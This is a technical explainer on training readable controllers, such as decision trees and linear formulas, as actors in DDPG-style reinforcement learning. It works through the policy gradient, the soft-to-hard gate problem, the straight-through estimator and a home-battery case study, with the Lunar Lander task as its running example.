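# Interpretable actors in DDPG-style reinforcement learning for continuous control

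## Deep deterministic policy gradient and what makes a controller interpretable

Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm for continuous control, in which a machine must repeatedly output real numbers, such as a joint torque or a steering angle, as its situation changes. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2015) introduced the algorithm and applied it to more than twenty simulated physics tasks. DDPG trains two functions, an actor and a critic, which are both normally neural networks. The actor maps the current situation to an action. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from an action, and training adjusts the actor's outputs to raise that estimate. After training, only the actor is used to control the machine.

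An interpretable actor replaces that network with something readable: a decision tree, a few linear formulas, a set of stored examples, fuzzy rules or an equation. Saulières (2026) reviewed more than 250 papers in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* and counted 54 that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that fit a readable model to an opaque policy afterwards. Much of the evidence for continuous control comes from DDPG's successors, TD3 and SAC, or from other training methods, so it matters which algorithm produced a given result.

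### A lander as the running example

In Lunar Lander, a standard test task, a controller uses a spacecraft's position, velocity and angle to set its engine thrust as it descends towards a landing pad. The Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* page describes the task in the documentation for a widely used library of simulated environments.

At every time step the agent (the learning controller) receives a *state*, here eight numbers: horizontal and vertical position, the two velocities, the tilt angle, its rate of change, and two yes-or-no values for whether each leg touches the ground. It then outputs an *action*, which in the continuous version is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1, one for the main engine and one for the side boosters. A main command below 0 leaves the engine off, while commands from 0 to 1 run it from half power to full. The simulation then advances one step and returns a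 new state and a *reward*, a single number. The reward goes up as the lander gets closer to the pad and slows down, and goes down as it tilts. Each frame of main-engine fire subtracts 0.3 points, each leg on the ground adds 10, and the episode ends with 100 points added for a safe landing or subtracted for a crash.

A *policy* is any rule that assigns actions to states, and in DDPG the actor is the policy. What the agent should maximise is the *return*, the sum of rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

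G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Lillicrap and colleagues used 0.99, at which a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one. Firing the engine to brake loses points now but prevents a crash many steps later, so an action has to be judged by the discounted sum of rewards rather than by the immediate reward alone. Anzalone (2026) makes the same point more generally in *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics*, arguing that a policy that always chooses the best immediate reward is suboptimal because an action's consequences unfold over many later steps.

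### How DDPG trains the actor

DDPG grew out of the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play Atari games from the screen. DQN has a critic but no actor. It estimates the value of every available action and picks the highest, which works when there are only a few actions. With a continuous action, such as a throttle setting, finding the best one means solving an optimisation problem at every time step. Dividing a continuous range into a few settings is of limited help, since an arm with seven joints and only three settings per joint already has 3⁷ = 2,187 possible actions. DDPG avoids this search by training an actor to output the high-value action directly.

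μ(s) is the actor's action in state s, and Q(s, a) is the critic's estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and following the actor from then on. Training repeats the following cycle.

To explore, the agent executes the actor's output μ(s) plus random noise. Without noise, a deterministic actor would take the same action every time it met the same state and never try others that might work better. Lillicrap and colleagues used Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise, in which successive values are correlated, so that a random push lasts long enough to move a body with inertia.

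DDPG stores each transition (s, a, r, s′), meaning the state, action, reward and next state, in a *replay buffer* that holds up to a million transitions and drops the oldest when full. Each update draws a random batch of 64. Consecutive transitions from the same descent are similar, so drawing at random makes the batch less correlated. The buffer also lets the algorithm use each transition many times. DDPG is an *off-policy* method, which means it improves the current actor with data that a different behaviour produced, in this case noisy, older versions of the actor.

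**Update the critic.** For each sampled transition the algorithm computes a target,

y = r + γQ′(s′, μ′(s′)),

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of carrying on from the next state. It then adjusts the critic to reduce the mean squared error over the batch of N transitions:

L = (1/N) Σ (y − Q(s, a))².

Suppose one step of the descent earned 1.2 points and the value of the next state is estimated at 150. The target is 1.2 + 0.99 × 150 = 149.7, so if the critic currently outputs 140 for this state and action, the update raises that output. Because part of the target is an estimate, errors in the critic can compound.

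**Update the actor.** The actor's parameters θ change so as to raise the critic's average estimate of the actor's own actions, J(θ) = (1/N) Σ Q(s, μ(s)). By the chain rule the gradient is

∇J = (1/N) Σ ∇ₐQ(s, a) · ∇μ(s), with a = μ(s).

The left factor comes from the critic and measures how the estimated return would change with slightly more or less thrust. The right factor comes from the actor and measures how each of its parameters affects the thrust. The next section works through both with numbers. The formula requires the action to vary smoothly with the parameters, but it doesn't require μ to be a neural network. A linear formula for μ meets this requirement, but a decision tree with hard yes-or-no branches does not.

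DDPG computes the critic's target using target networks, which are slowly updated copies of the critic and the actor, marked with primes. After every update, each copy moves a small fraction τ of the way towards the network it copies, θ′ ← τθ + (1 − τ)θ′, with τ = 0.001 in the original work. Otherwise the target would change abruptly with each update to the critic. When Lillicrap and colleagues trained without target networks, performance was very poor in many of their environments.

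"Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning" reports DDPG's results on a scale where random actions score 0 and a planner with full access to the simulated physics scores 1. Averaged over five runs, DDPG scored 0.95 at balancing a pole on a cart, 0.90 at running with a cheetah-like body and 0.68 at hopping on one leg. The paper acknowledges that training is not guaranteed to converge, because the actor and the critic are both non-linear approximators.

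### What TD3 and SAC changed

DDPG is vulnerable to errors in its critic because it trains the actor to choose actions the critic rates highly, including those it overrates. In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) compared DDPG's value estimates with the returns its policy earned on two locomotion tasks and found that the estimates were clearly too high. Their algorithm, TD3, changes DDPG in three ways. It trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates to build the target, updates the actor once for every two critic updates, and adds a small amount of clipped noise to the target action so that the actor cannot exploit a narrow spike in the critic. *HypEMBER* (2026), a method for controlling families of dynamical systems, builds on TD3.

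*Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) departs further from DDPG. Its method, SAC, replaces the deterministic actor with a random one that outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve and draws its action from it. The objective adds a bonus αH to the reward at each step, where H is the entropy of that distribution (a measure of its randomness) and α is the weight given to it. This keeps the agent exploring. It also made training more stable. In the paper's experiments, DDPG made no progress on a four-legged walker or a simulated humanoid, while SAC learned both. For evaluation, the researchers switched the randomness off and used the mean action, which generally produced higher rewards. A SAC-trained actor can therefore run as a fixed rule from state to action, as a DDPG-trained one does, and a person can read it in the same way.

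### Why the usual actor is opaque

Lillicrap and colleagues used networks with hidden layers of 400 and 300 units. Fitted to the lander, which has eight state values and two outputs, this layout has 3,600 + 120,300 + 602 = 124,502 weights and offsets, leaving aside the extra normalisation steps. That is close to the figure of about 130,000 that they give for their own networks. Computing a single pair of engine commands takes 123,800 multiplications. A person doing one every five seconds, without sleep, would take about a week, but the lander needs a new pair of commands at every time step.

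The way the weights interact makes the network harder to interpret than the arithmetic does. No weight in the middle of the network represents a rule like "brake harder when falling fast", because its effect on the thrust passes through 300 units that respond to mixtures of everything else. Each hidden unit also outputs zero whenever its input is negative, so the weights that matter change from state to state. Within a small region of states where the same units stay active, someone could write the network down as a linear formula with a final squashing step, but a slightly different tilt angle may change the formula.

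### Three tests for a readable actor

The word "interpretable" has no agreed technical meaning. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) showed that researchers used it for several distinct properties, often without saying which. Three questions matter most in deciding whether a controller is interpretable.

Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take its input and parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. For a controller, this means computing the action by hand. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of readable models for prediction, still uses this definition and limits the depth of its decision trees accordingly.

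Lipton uses "decomposability" to mean that every input, parameter and calculation in a model can be described in plain language. For example, a branch of a decision tree might read "if the lander falls faster than this".

One criterion for interpretability is whether an explanation of the controller holds for every state. Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023) stress this criterion in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*. They train decision trees with SAC to drive simulated cars, and they argue that an explanation valid only near one situation is not enough when the aim is to avoid collisions.

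Suppose the main engine's command is −2 × (vertical velocity) − 0.4. At a vertical velocity of −0.4 the command is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, which runs the engine at 70% power. At −0.1 the command is −0.2 and the engine stays off. The number 2 sets the strength of the braking, and the offset makes braking begin at a vertical velocity of −0.2. The rule is the same at every height and angle, so it passes all three tests. It is also a bad controller, and anyone can see why. It ignores tilt, so it would fire the main engine with the lander lying on its side. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that a readable model lets people decide whether to trust it, and they may well decide not to.

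Lipton also listed algorithmic transparency, which concerns whether the training procedure provably converges, and to what. DDPG lacks this property whichever actor it trains, because the critic is still a neural network. A reader can see that the rule brakes at −0.2 but not why the critic led training to −0.2 rather than −0.3.

### An interpretable actor and a post-hoc explanation

An interpretable actor is a controller that a person can read and that sets the thrust itself. With a *post-hoc explanation*, a neural network still sets the thrust, and the explanation is added after training. It might be a ranking of the state values that most influenced one command, or a *surrogate*, which is a small decision tree fitted to imitate the network. Such an explanation can be wrong about the network, or right only in some states. A later section covers how often that happens and when an explanation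 is good enough anyway.

Whether a readable policy counts as an interpretable actor depends on whether it is the deployed controller, not on how it was trained. Suppose an engineer trains a network with DDPG and then fits a tree to its actions, which is called *distillation*. If the tree controls the lander, it is an interpretable actor, and any mismatch with the original network matters only for performance. If the network controls the lander and the tree only documents it, the same mismatch makes the documentation false. Saulières instead classifies the literature by whether the readable policy imitates an opaque one, so many of the 34 surrogate works in that count could supply interpretable actors in the present sense.

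### Meaningful inputs and a small structure

A tree or a linear formula is not always readable. Rudin and colleagues define an interpretable model as one that obeys domain-specific constraints that make it easier for people to understand. Two such constraints come up in nearly every design for control.

A controller is interpretable only if its inputs mean something to the reader. Lillicrap and colleagues also trained DDPG from camera images, with nine 64-by-64 layers per observation, or 36,864 numbers. Even a short decision tree is hard to interpret if it branches on whether pixel 20,113 exceeds 0.4. Named inputs can also mislead if their units are inconsistent, as they are in the lander's state. According to the Farama Foundation, the horizontal velocity must be multiplied by 5 and the vertical by 7.5 to give distance units per second. A threshold of 0.2 therefore means a speed of 1.0 horizontally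 but 1.5 vertically, and a reader who compares the raw thresholds would wrongly think the speeds are equal. Lipton also warns that the weight on one input in a linear formula depends on which other inputs the formula includes, and can even change sign when one is added or removed.

The structure must also stay small. Lipton denies that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are inherently interpretable, and suggests that a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Size can mean the size of the whole structure or the amount of computation needed to choose one action. A full tree ten levels deep has 1,023 branching points, but each action takes only ten comparisons, so a person could easily compute what the tree does in a given state without understanding what it does overall. Linear controllers grow with the number of observed values and actions. The cheetah in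 Lillicrap's tests has 17 observed values and 6 actions, so a single linear controller for it contains 102 weights and 6 offsets, and a second controller for a different phase of the stride would add more. Designers usually simplify these formulas by forcing most weights to zero. Paleja and colleagues show a lander tree in which every branching point tests one state value and every formula at the end of a branch uses one.

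### The tasks that recur

*Inverted Pendulum*, in which a cart must keep a pole upright, is the easiest of the standard tests. According to the Farama Foundation's *Inverted Pendulum* page, the state has four values (the cart's position, the pole's angle and the two velocities), and the only action is a sideways force. The reward is 1 for each step the pole stays within 0.2 radians of vertical, and episodes are limited to 1,000 steps by default, so a perfect score is 1,000. Almost every algorithm achieves this, so success shows little more than that a readable actor can learn at all. *Lunar Lander* is next in difficulty, and an episode counts as solved if it scores at least 200 points.

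The harder tasks mostly run on MuJoCo, a physics engine whose name stands for Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact. In its locomotion tasks a simulated body with one leg (Hopper), two legs (Walker2d, HalfCheetah) or four (Ant) has to move forward, and the actor must coordinate several joints at once. Returns have no natural ceiling and differ in scale from task to task. Fujimoto and colleagues provide a useful yardstick, with the best average return over ten runs of a million steps each. They tested DDPG twice, once in a public implementation and once with their own network layout and settings:

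| Task | DDPG, public code | DDPG, re-tuned | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted Pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hopper | 2,020 | 1,860 | 3,564 |
| Walker2d | 1,844 | 3,098 | 4,683 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,306 | 8,577 | 9,637 |
| Ant | 1,005 | 889 | 4,372 |

On HalfCheetah, DDPG's score varied by more than 5,000 points depending on its settings, nearly five times the remaining gap to TD3. A readable actor reported to outperform DDPG on this task may therefore have been compared with a poorly configured version.

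Simulated driving is less standardised because the roads and rewards differ between studies, so a driving score means little outside the comparison it came from. Lillicrap and colleagues used the racing game Torcs, where the actor sets acceleration, braking and steering and is rewarded for speed along the track. Some of their runs completed a lap, and others never learned to drive sensibly. Paleja and colleagues tested their trees in four simulated driving scenarios and in two driving domains that copy the lane geometry of American interstates. In the earlier *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2022), Paleja, Niu and colleagues also ran their trees on 14 physical robot cars.

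## How a readable actor learns from a neural critic

The formula that lets a readable actor learn from a neural critic is a year older than DDPG. Silver, Lever and colleagues proved it in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2014). Before then, researchers believed that a deterministic policy had no gradient, or that finding one required a model of the environment.

### Deriving the actor update

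Changing the actor's parameters θ changes both the action in the current state and the states the agent reaches afterwards. The proof shows that the agent can estimate the gradient of the expected return J without having to work out how the visited states shift, which would be difficult without a model.

Let V(s) be the return that the actor earns from state s onwards. It equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state s′:

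V(s) = Q(s, μ(s)) = r(s, μ(s)) + γE[V(s′)].

The parameters affect both the action μ(s) taken now and the later actions that determine V(s′). Differentiating gives

∇θV(s) = ∇ₐQ(s, a) · ∇θμ(s) + γE[∇θV(s′)], with a = μ(s).

The term containing Q covers everything that follows from changing the present action, including the different next state, because Q already counts the value of wherever an action leads. What remains is the same gradient one step later. Expanding it in the same way, again and again, leaves a discounted sum of the Q terms along the actor's path. Averaging over starting states gives the deterministic policy gradient:

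∇θJ = E[∇ₐQ(s, a) · ∇θμ(s)], with a = μ(s).

The expectation is over the states the actor visits, with later states discounted. The actor only has to supply ∇θμ, the rate at which its action changes with each parameter. A linear formula, an equation with adjustable constants, a set of smoothly blended fuzzy rules and a tree with soft branches can all do this. Silver and colleagues trained linear actors on three small control tasks, where the actors slightly outperformed two methods that used stochastic policies.

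The proof of the deterministic policy gradient theorem requires more conditions than calculating the gradient does. According to the supplement to *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, the action must also vary continuously with the state, and the rewards and transition probabilities must vary smoothly with the action. Lunar Lander violates the smoothness condition with any actor, because its main engine jumps from off to half power when the command crosses 0. The proof also needs some randomness in the transitions, and in some simple deterministic examples the gradient doesn't exist. DDPG often works on such tasks anyway, but without the theorem's guarantee.

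### One update by hand

Suppose the actor is a = kx + b, where x is a single state value, with k = 0.4 and b = 0.1. In a state where x = 0.5, the action is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.3. Suppose also that the critic's estimate in this state is Q = −(a − 1)², which peaks at an action of 1. Its slope at the current action is

∂Q/∂a = −2(0.3 − 1) = 1.4,

so a larger action would raise the estimate. The action changes by x = 0.5 for each unit of k and by 1 for each unit of b. The chain rule gives gradients of 1.4 × 0.5 = 0.7 for k and 1.4 × 1 = 1.4 for b. With a step size of 0.1, k becomes 0.47 and b becomes 0.24, and the action in the same state rises to 0.475.

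A real update averages over a batch, and every state in the batch shares the same k and b. The example now gets a second state, x = −0.5, where the critic's estimate peaks at an action of −1. The actor currently outputs −0.1 there, the critic's slope is −1.8, and the gradients are 0.9 for k and −1.8 for b. The averages over both states are 0.8 and −0.2, so one step gives k = 0.48 and b = 0.08. Both actions move toward their peaks, to 0.32 and −0.16. Repeating the update leads to k = 2 and b = 0, which fits both peaks exactly.

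If we add a third state, x = 0, with its peak at 0.6, no straight line fits all three peaks. Training settles at k = 2 and b = 0.2, and the actor misses every peak by a little. Unlike a large network, which could fit each peak, a small readable actor has to compromise, and the mix of states in the replay buffer determines how. DDPG's version of the gradient averages over those stored states, not over the ones the current actor visits, and Silver and colleagues note that it also drops a term from the exact derivative. A two-parameter actor can therefore lose accuracy in states it visits often in order to fit states that only older, noisier versions of it reached.

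### Where a hard choice stops the gradient

Many readable actors choose between options, for example "if x is above c, take action a₁, otherwise take a₂". The component that makes this choice is a gate. A soft gate blends the two actions:

p = σ(α(x − c)), a = p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₂.

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, c is the threshold and α sets how steep the rise is. The action changes with the threshold at the rate

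∂a/∂c = −αp(1 − p)(a₁ − a₂).

Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, derived the same p(1 − p) factor for the branches of a soft decision tree. The size of αp(1 − p) depends on the steepness and on how far the state lies from the threshold:

| Steepness α | At the threshold | 0.1 away | 0.5 away |
|---|---|---|---|
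| 1 | 0.25 | 0.249 | 0.235 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 1.97 | 0.066 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.0045 | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ |

As α rises from 1 to 100, the number of states in the table that help to move the threshold falls from all of them to almost none, but a state exactly on the threshold has a hundred times the effect. In a truly hard gate, p is exactly 0 or 1, so the factor is zero in every state away from the threshold. The values a₁ and a₂ can still learn, because the one the gate selects receives the critic's full slope. A hard tree trained this way would therefore tune its final actions but never move its branching points. *SPOT* (2025), a method for optimising tree policies, gives this discontinuity as the reason that ordinary gradient training fails on decision trees.

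The threshold does affect the return, however. If the critic is held fixed and f(c) is the density of states at the threshold, the exact derivative for a hard gate is

dJ/dc = f(c) · [Q(c, a₂) − Q(c, a₁)].

Moving the threshold slightly changes the action only for states right next to it, and the gain for those states is the difference in value between the two actions. A batch of 64 sampled states will almost never contain one exactly at the threshold, so the sampled gradient is almost always zero, even when the true gradient is large. A steep soft gate gets the average gradient about right, but through rare, very large contributions that make training erratic.

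### The soft-to-hard gap

An actor trained with a soft gate may behave quite differently once the gate is hardened. For example, a soft gate at p = 0.5 between the actions +1 and −1 outputs 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. If coasting (action 0) is the best action in that state, the critic's slope there is zero, so the gate gets no update from that state. After hardening, the gate can output only +1 or −1, so the actor can't coast.

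This problem extends beyond a few states near the threshold. With α = 2 and c = 0, the soft gate between +1 and −1 outputs tanh(x), which is close to x for small x. Training has therefore produced a smooth controller that pushes gently for small errors and harder for large ones. Once hardened, it pushes at full strength in one direction or the other. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes this behaviour in a threshold-based tree that balances a pole. Unlike a neural network, the tree cannot hold the pole at zero, so it keeps the pole swinging within a bounded range while the applied force switches sign.

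A second mismatch comes from simplifying the test itself. In a soft tree, each branching point usually weighs all the inputs, and hardening keeps only the input with the largest weight. Suppose a branching point has weights 2 and 1 and an offset of 1, and the state is (0.2, 3). The full sum is positive, 0.4 + 3 − 1 = 2.4, so the soft tree leans strongly towards "true". Hardening keeps only the first input, so the sum becomes 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 and the hard tree takes the opposite branch. The resulting losses, covered in the next section, can be severe. When Silva and colleagues' tree, trained with the on-policy method PPO, was hardened, its average lander score fell from 97.9 to −88.

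### Training an actor that makes hard choices

One remedy is annealing, or raising α gradually so that the soft gate is nearly hard by the end of training, but this has the drawback shown in the table above. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes the same trade-off in terms of temperature, the inverse of steepness: a low temperature reduces the gradient's bias but increases its variance. Paleja and colleagues kept the temperature at 1 when choosing which input each branching point tests, because values near zero can make training unstable.

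They relied instead on the *straight-through estimator*, which uses the hard decision to compute the action and the soft decision to compute the gradient. Bengio, Léonard and Courville, in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013), credit the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. In code it takes one line:

h = h_hard + h_soft − stop(h_soft),

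where "stop" keeps a number's value but tells the software to treat it as a constant when differentiating. If the soft gate is at 0.6, the output is 1 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 1, exactly the hard decision, while the gradient is that of the 0.6. The actor that collects experience during training is then the same hard tree that an engineer would deploy, so the soft-to-hard gap disappears. Paleja and colleagues apply the estimator to the choice of branch, to the choice of input at each branching point and to the choice of inputs in the formulas at the ends of the branches.

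However, the estimator's gradient can be wrong. Suppose the gate selects +1 over −1, and the critic's estimate is Q = −(a − 0.2)². The action +1 scores −0.64 and −1 scores −1.44, so the gate has chosen correctly. But the critic's slope at +1 is −1.6, because a slightly smaller action would be better. The estimator multiplies this slope by 2, the distance between the two actions, and gets −3.2. The update therefore lowers p and pushes the gate towards −1, the worse action. If the gate flips, the slope at −1 is +2.4 and the update pushes it back. The gate can keep switching back and forth around its threshold, and the branch that a state ends up in may depend on when training stops.

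The estimator goes wrong here because it uses the slope at one action to estimate the difference in value between two actions. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) explains that, on average, it gives a first-order approximation of the true gradient. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) points out that this approximation is good when the function that follows the choice is nearly linear and poor otherwise. In DDPG, that function is the critic. For the quadratic critic above, the error equals the squared distance between the two actions, so it is 4 when they are 2 apart and 0.01 when they are 0.1 apart. The estimator should therefore work better for trees whose neighbouring branches give similar actions near the boundary than for trees that switch between extremes.

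Bengio and colleagues call the straight-through method "clearly a biased estimator" and say it has the right sign for a single layer of units, though not necessarily for several. The example shows that the sign can be wrong even for a single gate when the critic curves between the two actions. *AAC* (2026), which concerns shortest-path search, contains a similar reversal, with a true slope of +3 and a straight-through slope of −3. It also proves that no continuous function matching the hard objective at both ends of the choice has the straight-through update as its slope.

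Versions of the estimator also differ in whether they keep the factor p(1 − p). *Switchable Activation Networks* (2026) keeps it, so a gate that is already close to 0 or 1 barely learns. Bengio and colleagues got better results without it. But *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks* (2026) summarises a later analysis by Yin and colleagues, which found that the version that treats the hard step as the identity function can be unstable near certain local minima. The gradient estimates from a better-chosen version pointed in broadly the right direction on average. These results are for neural networks with hard units and may not carry over to trees.

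In practice the method trains good controllers. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) also optimises trees with one input per branching point directly by policy gradient, and reports no information loss, meaning that the trees need no conversion after training. But noise can bring back the gap between the soft and hardened trees. When Paleja and colleagues added random noise to the soft choices, a common technique called Gumbel-softmax, the score of one of their SAC-trained lander trees fell from 258 to 162, and then to 62 once they hardened it.

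Gradient-free search avoids the problem by changing the actor, running some episodes and keeping the change if the return improves. It needs no gradient through the gate and doesn't require a critic. However, the large number of candidates makes the search difficult. A lander tree with seven branching points, each testing one of eight state values, has 8⁷ = 2,097,152 possible assignments of inputs, even before thresholds are set. A compromise would be to score both branches with the critic and compare Q(s, a₁) with Q(s, a₂) directly. In the example above, the values are −0.64 and −1.44, which rank the branches correctly, but the number of evaluations doubles with every level of the tree.

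Distillation, which trains a tree to copy a neural network, also avoids differentiating the tree, but the tree may perform much worse than the network. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), a tree distilled from a SAC-trained network scored 5,023 on HalfCheetah, while the network scored 8,898. A later section compares distillation with direct training.

### Changing the actor in DDPG, TD3 and SAC

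Most of DDPG stays the same when a readable actor replaces the network. The critic receives only states, actions and rewards, so its training rule doesn't depend on how the actor computed an action. The replay buffer doesn't change either. DDPG adds exploration noise outside the actor, so the deployed formula doesn't include it. Silver and colleagues thought this would be useful in robotics, where an engineer may have a differentiable controller but no way to inject noise into it.

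Lillicrap and colleagues normalised the state values with running averages before the actor used them. A threshold learned in normalised units means little to a reader until it is converted back. For example, if vertical velocity has a mean of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2, a normalised threshold of 0.5 is a raw threshold of −0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = −0.2. The slowly updated copy of the actor is less stable when the actor is a hard tree. A branching point with weights 0.51 and 0.50 tests only the first input, but a tiny update can make it test the second instead. This can cause sudden changes in the copy's actions and therefore in the critic's targets.

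TD3 uses the same kind of actor gradient as DDPG, so any actor that works in one can be used in the other. TD3's twin critics and delayed actor updates should help a readable actor just as they help a neural network actor, because both learn by following the critic's gradient.

In SAC, the actor must also output a spread. Paleja and colleagues store one at the end of each branch and ignore it after training. The action can be written as a = m(s) + uε, where m is the readable formula, u is the spread and ε is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. The critic's slope at the sampled action passes to the parameters of m as in DDPG. In the worked example, the average slope over the random draws is still 1.4. Leaving aside SAC's entropy bonus, Silver and colleagues' second theorem shows that, under suitable conditions, the gradient for a random policy approaches the deterministic gradient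 as the spread shrinks to zero.

In *SPLIT-PO*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Hellouin de Menibus (2025) used the same tree design with both DDPG and SAC, choosing the algorithm to suit the task. This shows that the design works with either algorithm, but not that it would score the same with both. SAC trains a tree to act well despite the randomness in its own actions, so the tree's mean action may leave safety margins that a DDPG-trained tree's action would not. PPO, which Silva and colleagues used, differs more from DDPG. It makes actions more likely when they turn out better than expected and does not use the critic's slope with respect to the action, so its results provide little evidence about how a readable actor copes with errors in that slope.

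### What the neural critic leaves unexplained

A person can understand a readable actor without consulting the critic, but the critic determined what the actor learned. In the worked example, k rose from 0.4 to 0.47 because the critic's slope was 1.4. In a real run, that slope comes from a network with many thousands of weights. An engineer can plot the network's estimate for every thrust setting in one state and see where it peaks, but the plot doesn't show why it peaks there.

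The critic's slope can also be wrong when its value estimates look accurate. OpenAI's tutorial *Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* notes that the method assumes a critic that is differentiable in the action, but differentiability does not make the slope correct. Suppose the true value is −(a − 1)² and the critic has learned −(a − 1)² − 0.05 sin(40a). Its estimate is never off by more than 0.05, but at a = 0.3 its slope is about −0.29 instead of 1.4, so the actor moves away from the best action, a = 1. Silver and colleagues warn that a learned critic's gradient may not point uphill. Lillicrap and colleagues compared their critics' estimates with the returns from test episodes and found them accurate on simple tasks and worse on harder ones, although DDPG still learned good policies there.

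A readable actor lets a reader see the effects of such errors but does not prevent them. Hellouin de Menibus writes that trees can still encode flawed or unsafe decisions, especially after training on a weak reward signal. A reader may notice from the tree that a lander brakes too late, but the tree does not show whether the cause was the reward, the critic or too little experience.

In principle, the critic can be readable too. For the actor a = kx + b, Silver and colleagues' theory allows a critic whose slope with respect to the action is w₁x + w₂, a formula as short as the actor's. Under further conditions on how the weights are fitted, this critic gives the exact policy gradient. But it is useful only close to the current action, and Silver and colleagues note that this kind of linear critic can diverge when it learns from off-policy data.

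A tree looks no easier to train as a critic than as an actor. Silva and colleagues studied a four-state chain in which the best threshold was 2.5. When the tree represented action values, the threshold's update was zero at five points, only one of them correct, whereas a tree representing the policy had a single such point, at about 2.465. The example is tiny and has only two actions, so it is weak evidence about continuous control, but it supports the usual practice of pairing a readable actor with a neural critic. Hellouin de Menibus also uses a tree for the actor and a separate value network for the critic.

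## Decision trees as actors

A decision tree passes each state through a series of yes-or-no tests until the state reaches a leaf at the end of a branch, which supplies the action. Yes-or-no tests give DDPG no gradient for their thresholds, so most methods for training a tree actor use a soft tree, in which a state can pass a test to some degree. These methods differ mainly in when they switch the tree to yes-or-no tests.

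### The differentiable decision tree

Suárez and Lutsko designed a differentiable tree in 1999 for prediction from fixed data sets. Silva and colleagues brought it into reinforcement learning, where earlier researchers had grown trees greedily or relearned the whole tree as the policy improved. A differentiable tree keeps its shape, and each update can adjust all its tests and leaves together.

At each branching point the tree computes

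y = σ(α(w·x − b)),

where x is the state, w holds one weight for each state value, b is the threshold and α is the steepness. The result y lies between 0 and 1 and gives the share of the state that goes down the "true" branch, while 1 − y goes down the "false" branch. Multiplying the shares along a path gives the path probability, which is the weight of the leaf at its end. Take a tree with three branching points, where y₁ belongs to the first test and y₂ and y₃ belong to the tests on its true and false sides. Its action is

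a = L₁y₁y₂ + L₂y₁(1 − y₂) + L₃(1 − y₁)y₃ + L₄(1 − y₁)(1 − y₃),

where L₁ to L₄ are the outputs of the four leaves.

Suppose that in some state of the lander y₁ = 0.8, y₂ = 0.6 and y₃ = 0.1, and the leaves hold main-engine commands of 0.9, −1, 0.5 and −1. The path probabilities are 0.48, 0.32, 0.02 and 0.18, so the soft tree's command is 0.432 − 0.32 + 0.01 − 0.18 = −0.058 and the engine stays off. A hard tree with the same numbers takes the more likely branch twice and reaches the first leaf, whose command of 0.9 runs the engine at 95% power.

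The soft tree is also hard to read because every leaf affects every action. In a lander tree with seven branching points, each weighing all eight state values, a reader would need 56 weights, seven thresholds and eight leaf outputs to work out a single engine command.

Silva and colleagues worked with discrete actions, so their leaves hold a probability for each action instead of a number such as a thrust. When they harden a trained tree, they divide each threshold by the one weight its test keeps, so a reader can compare the threshold with the raw state value. Each leaf keeps only its most probable action. They also trained rule lists, in which the true side of every test leads to a leaf, so a reader can check the conditions in order and find the action for the first one that holds.

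### A tree inside DDPG for a home battery

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning-based Home Energy Management Systems using Differentiable Decision Trees* (Gokhale et al., 2024) uses a differentiable decision tree as the actor in DDPG. The actor controls when a 10 kWh battery charges and discharges in a Belgian house with solar panels. Its inputs are the current electricity price, the charge in the battery, the household's demand and the solar output. The household pays hourly market prices for energy and a tariff based on its peak power, so a good controller stores energy when it is cheap and avoids drawing a lot of power at once.

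Charging power is naturally continuous, but Gokhale and colleagues allowed only five settings, to make the policy easier to explain. Standard DDPG cannot train an actor with discrete actions, so they borrowed a change from a discrete version of SAC. Each leaf holds a probability for every setting, and the actor maximises the critic's average over all five:

J = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s, a),

where π(a|s) is the probability that the tree gives to setting a. Suppose the critic expects the household to pay €2 from now on if the battery charges and €3 if it stays idle. Moving 0.1 of probability from idling to charging then improves J by €0.10. The update compares the critic's values for whole actions and never uses its slope with respect to the action. The experiment therefore avoids the slope errors described in the previous section, and it cannot show how well a tree copes with them.

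Averaged over five runs, the mean daily cost was €3.34 for the neural actor and €3.47 for a tree of depth 2 (two tests per decision). The tree's cost was about 26% lower than the €4.70 of a rule-based controller of the kind built into commercial batteries. Trees of depth 3 had a lower mean cost than every other controller, including the neural actor. Gokhale and colleagues call the study preliminary, and one household and five runs are weak evidence that a tree can beat a network.

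One of the depth-2 trees charges the battery only when both the price and the demand are low, a rule simple enough for a homeowner to check against common sense.

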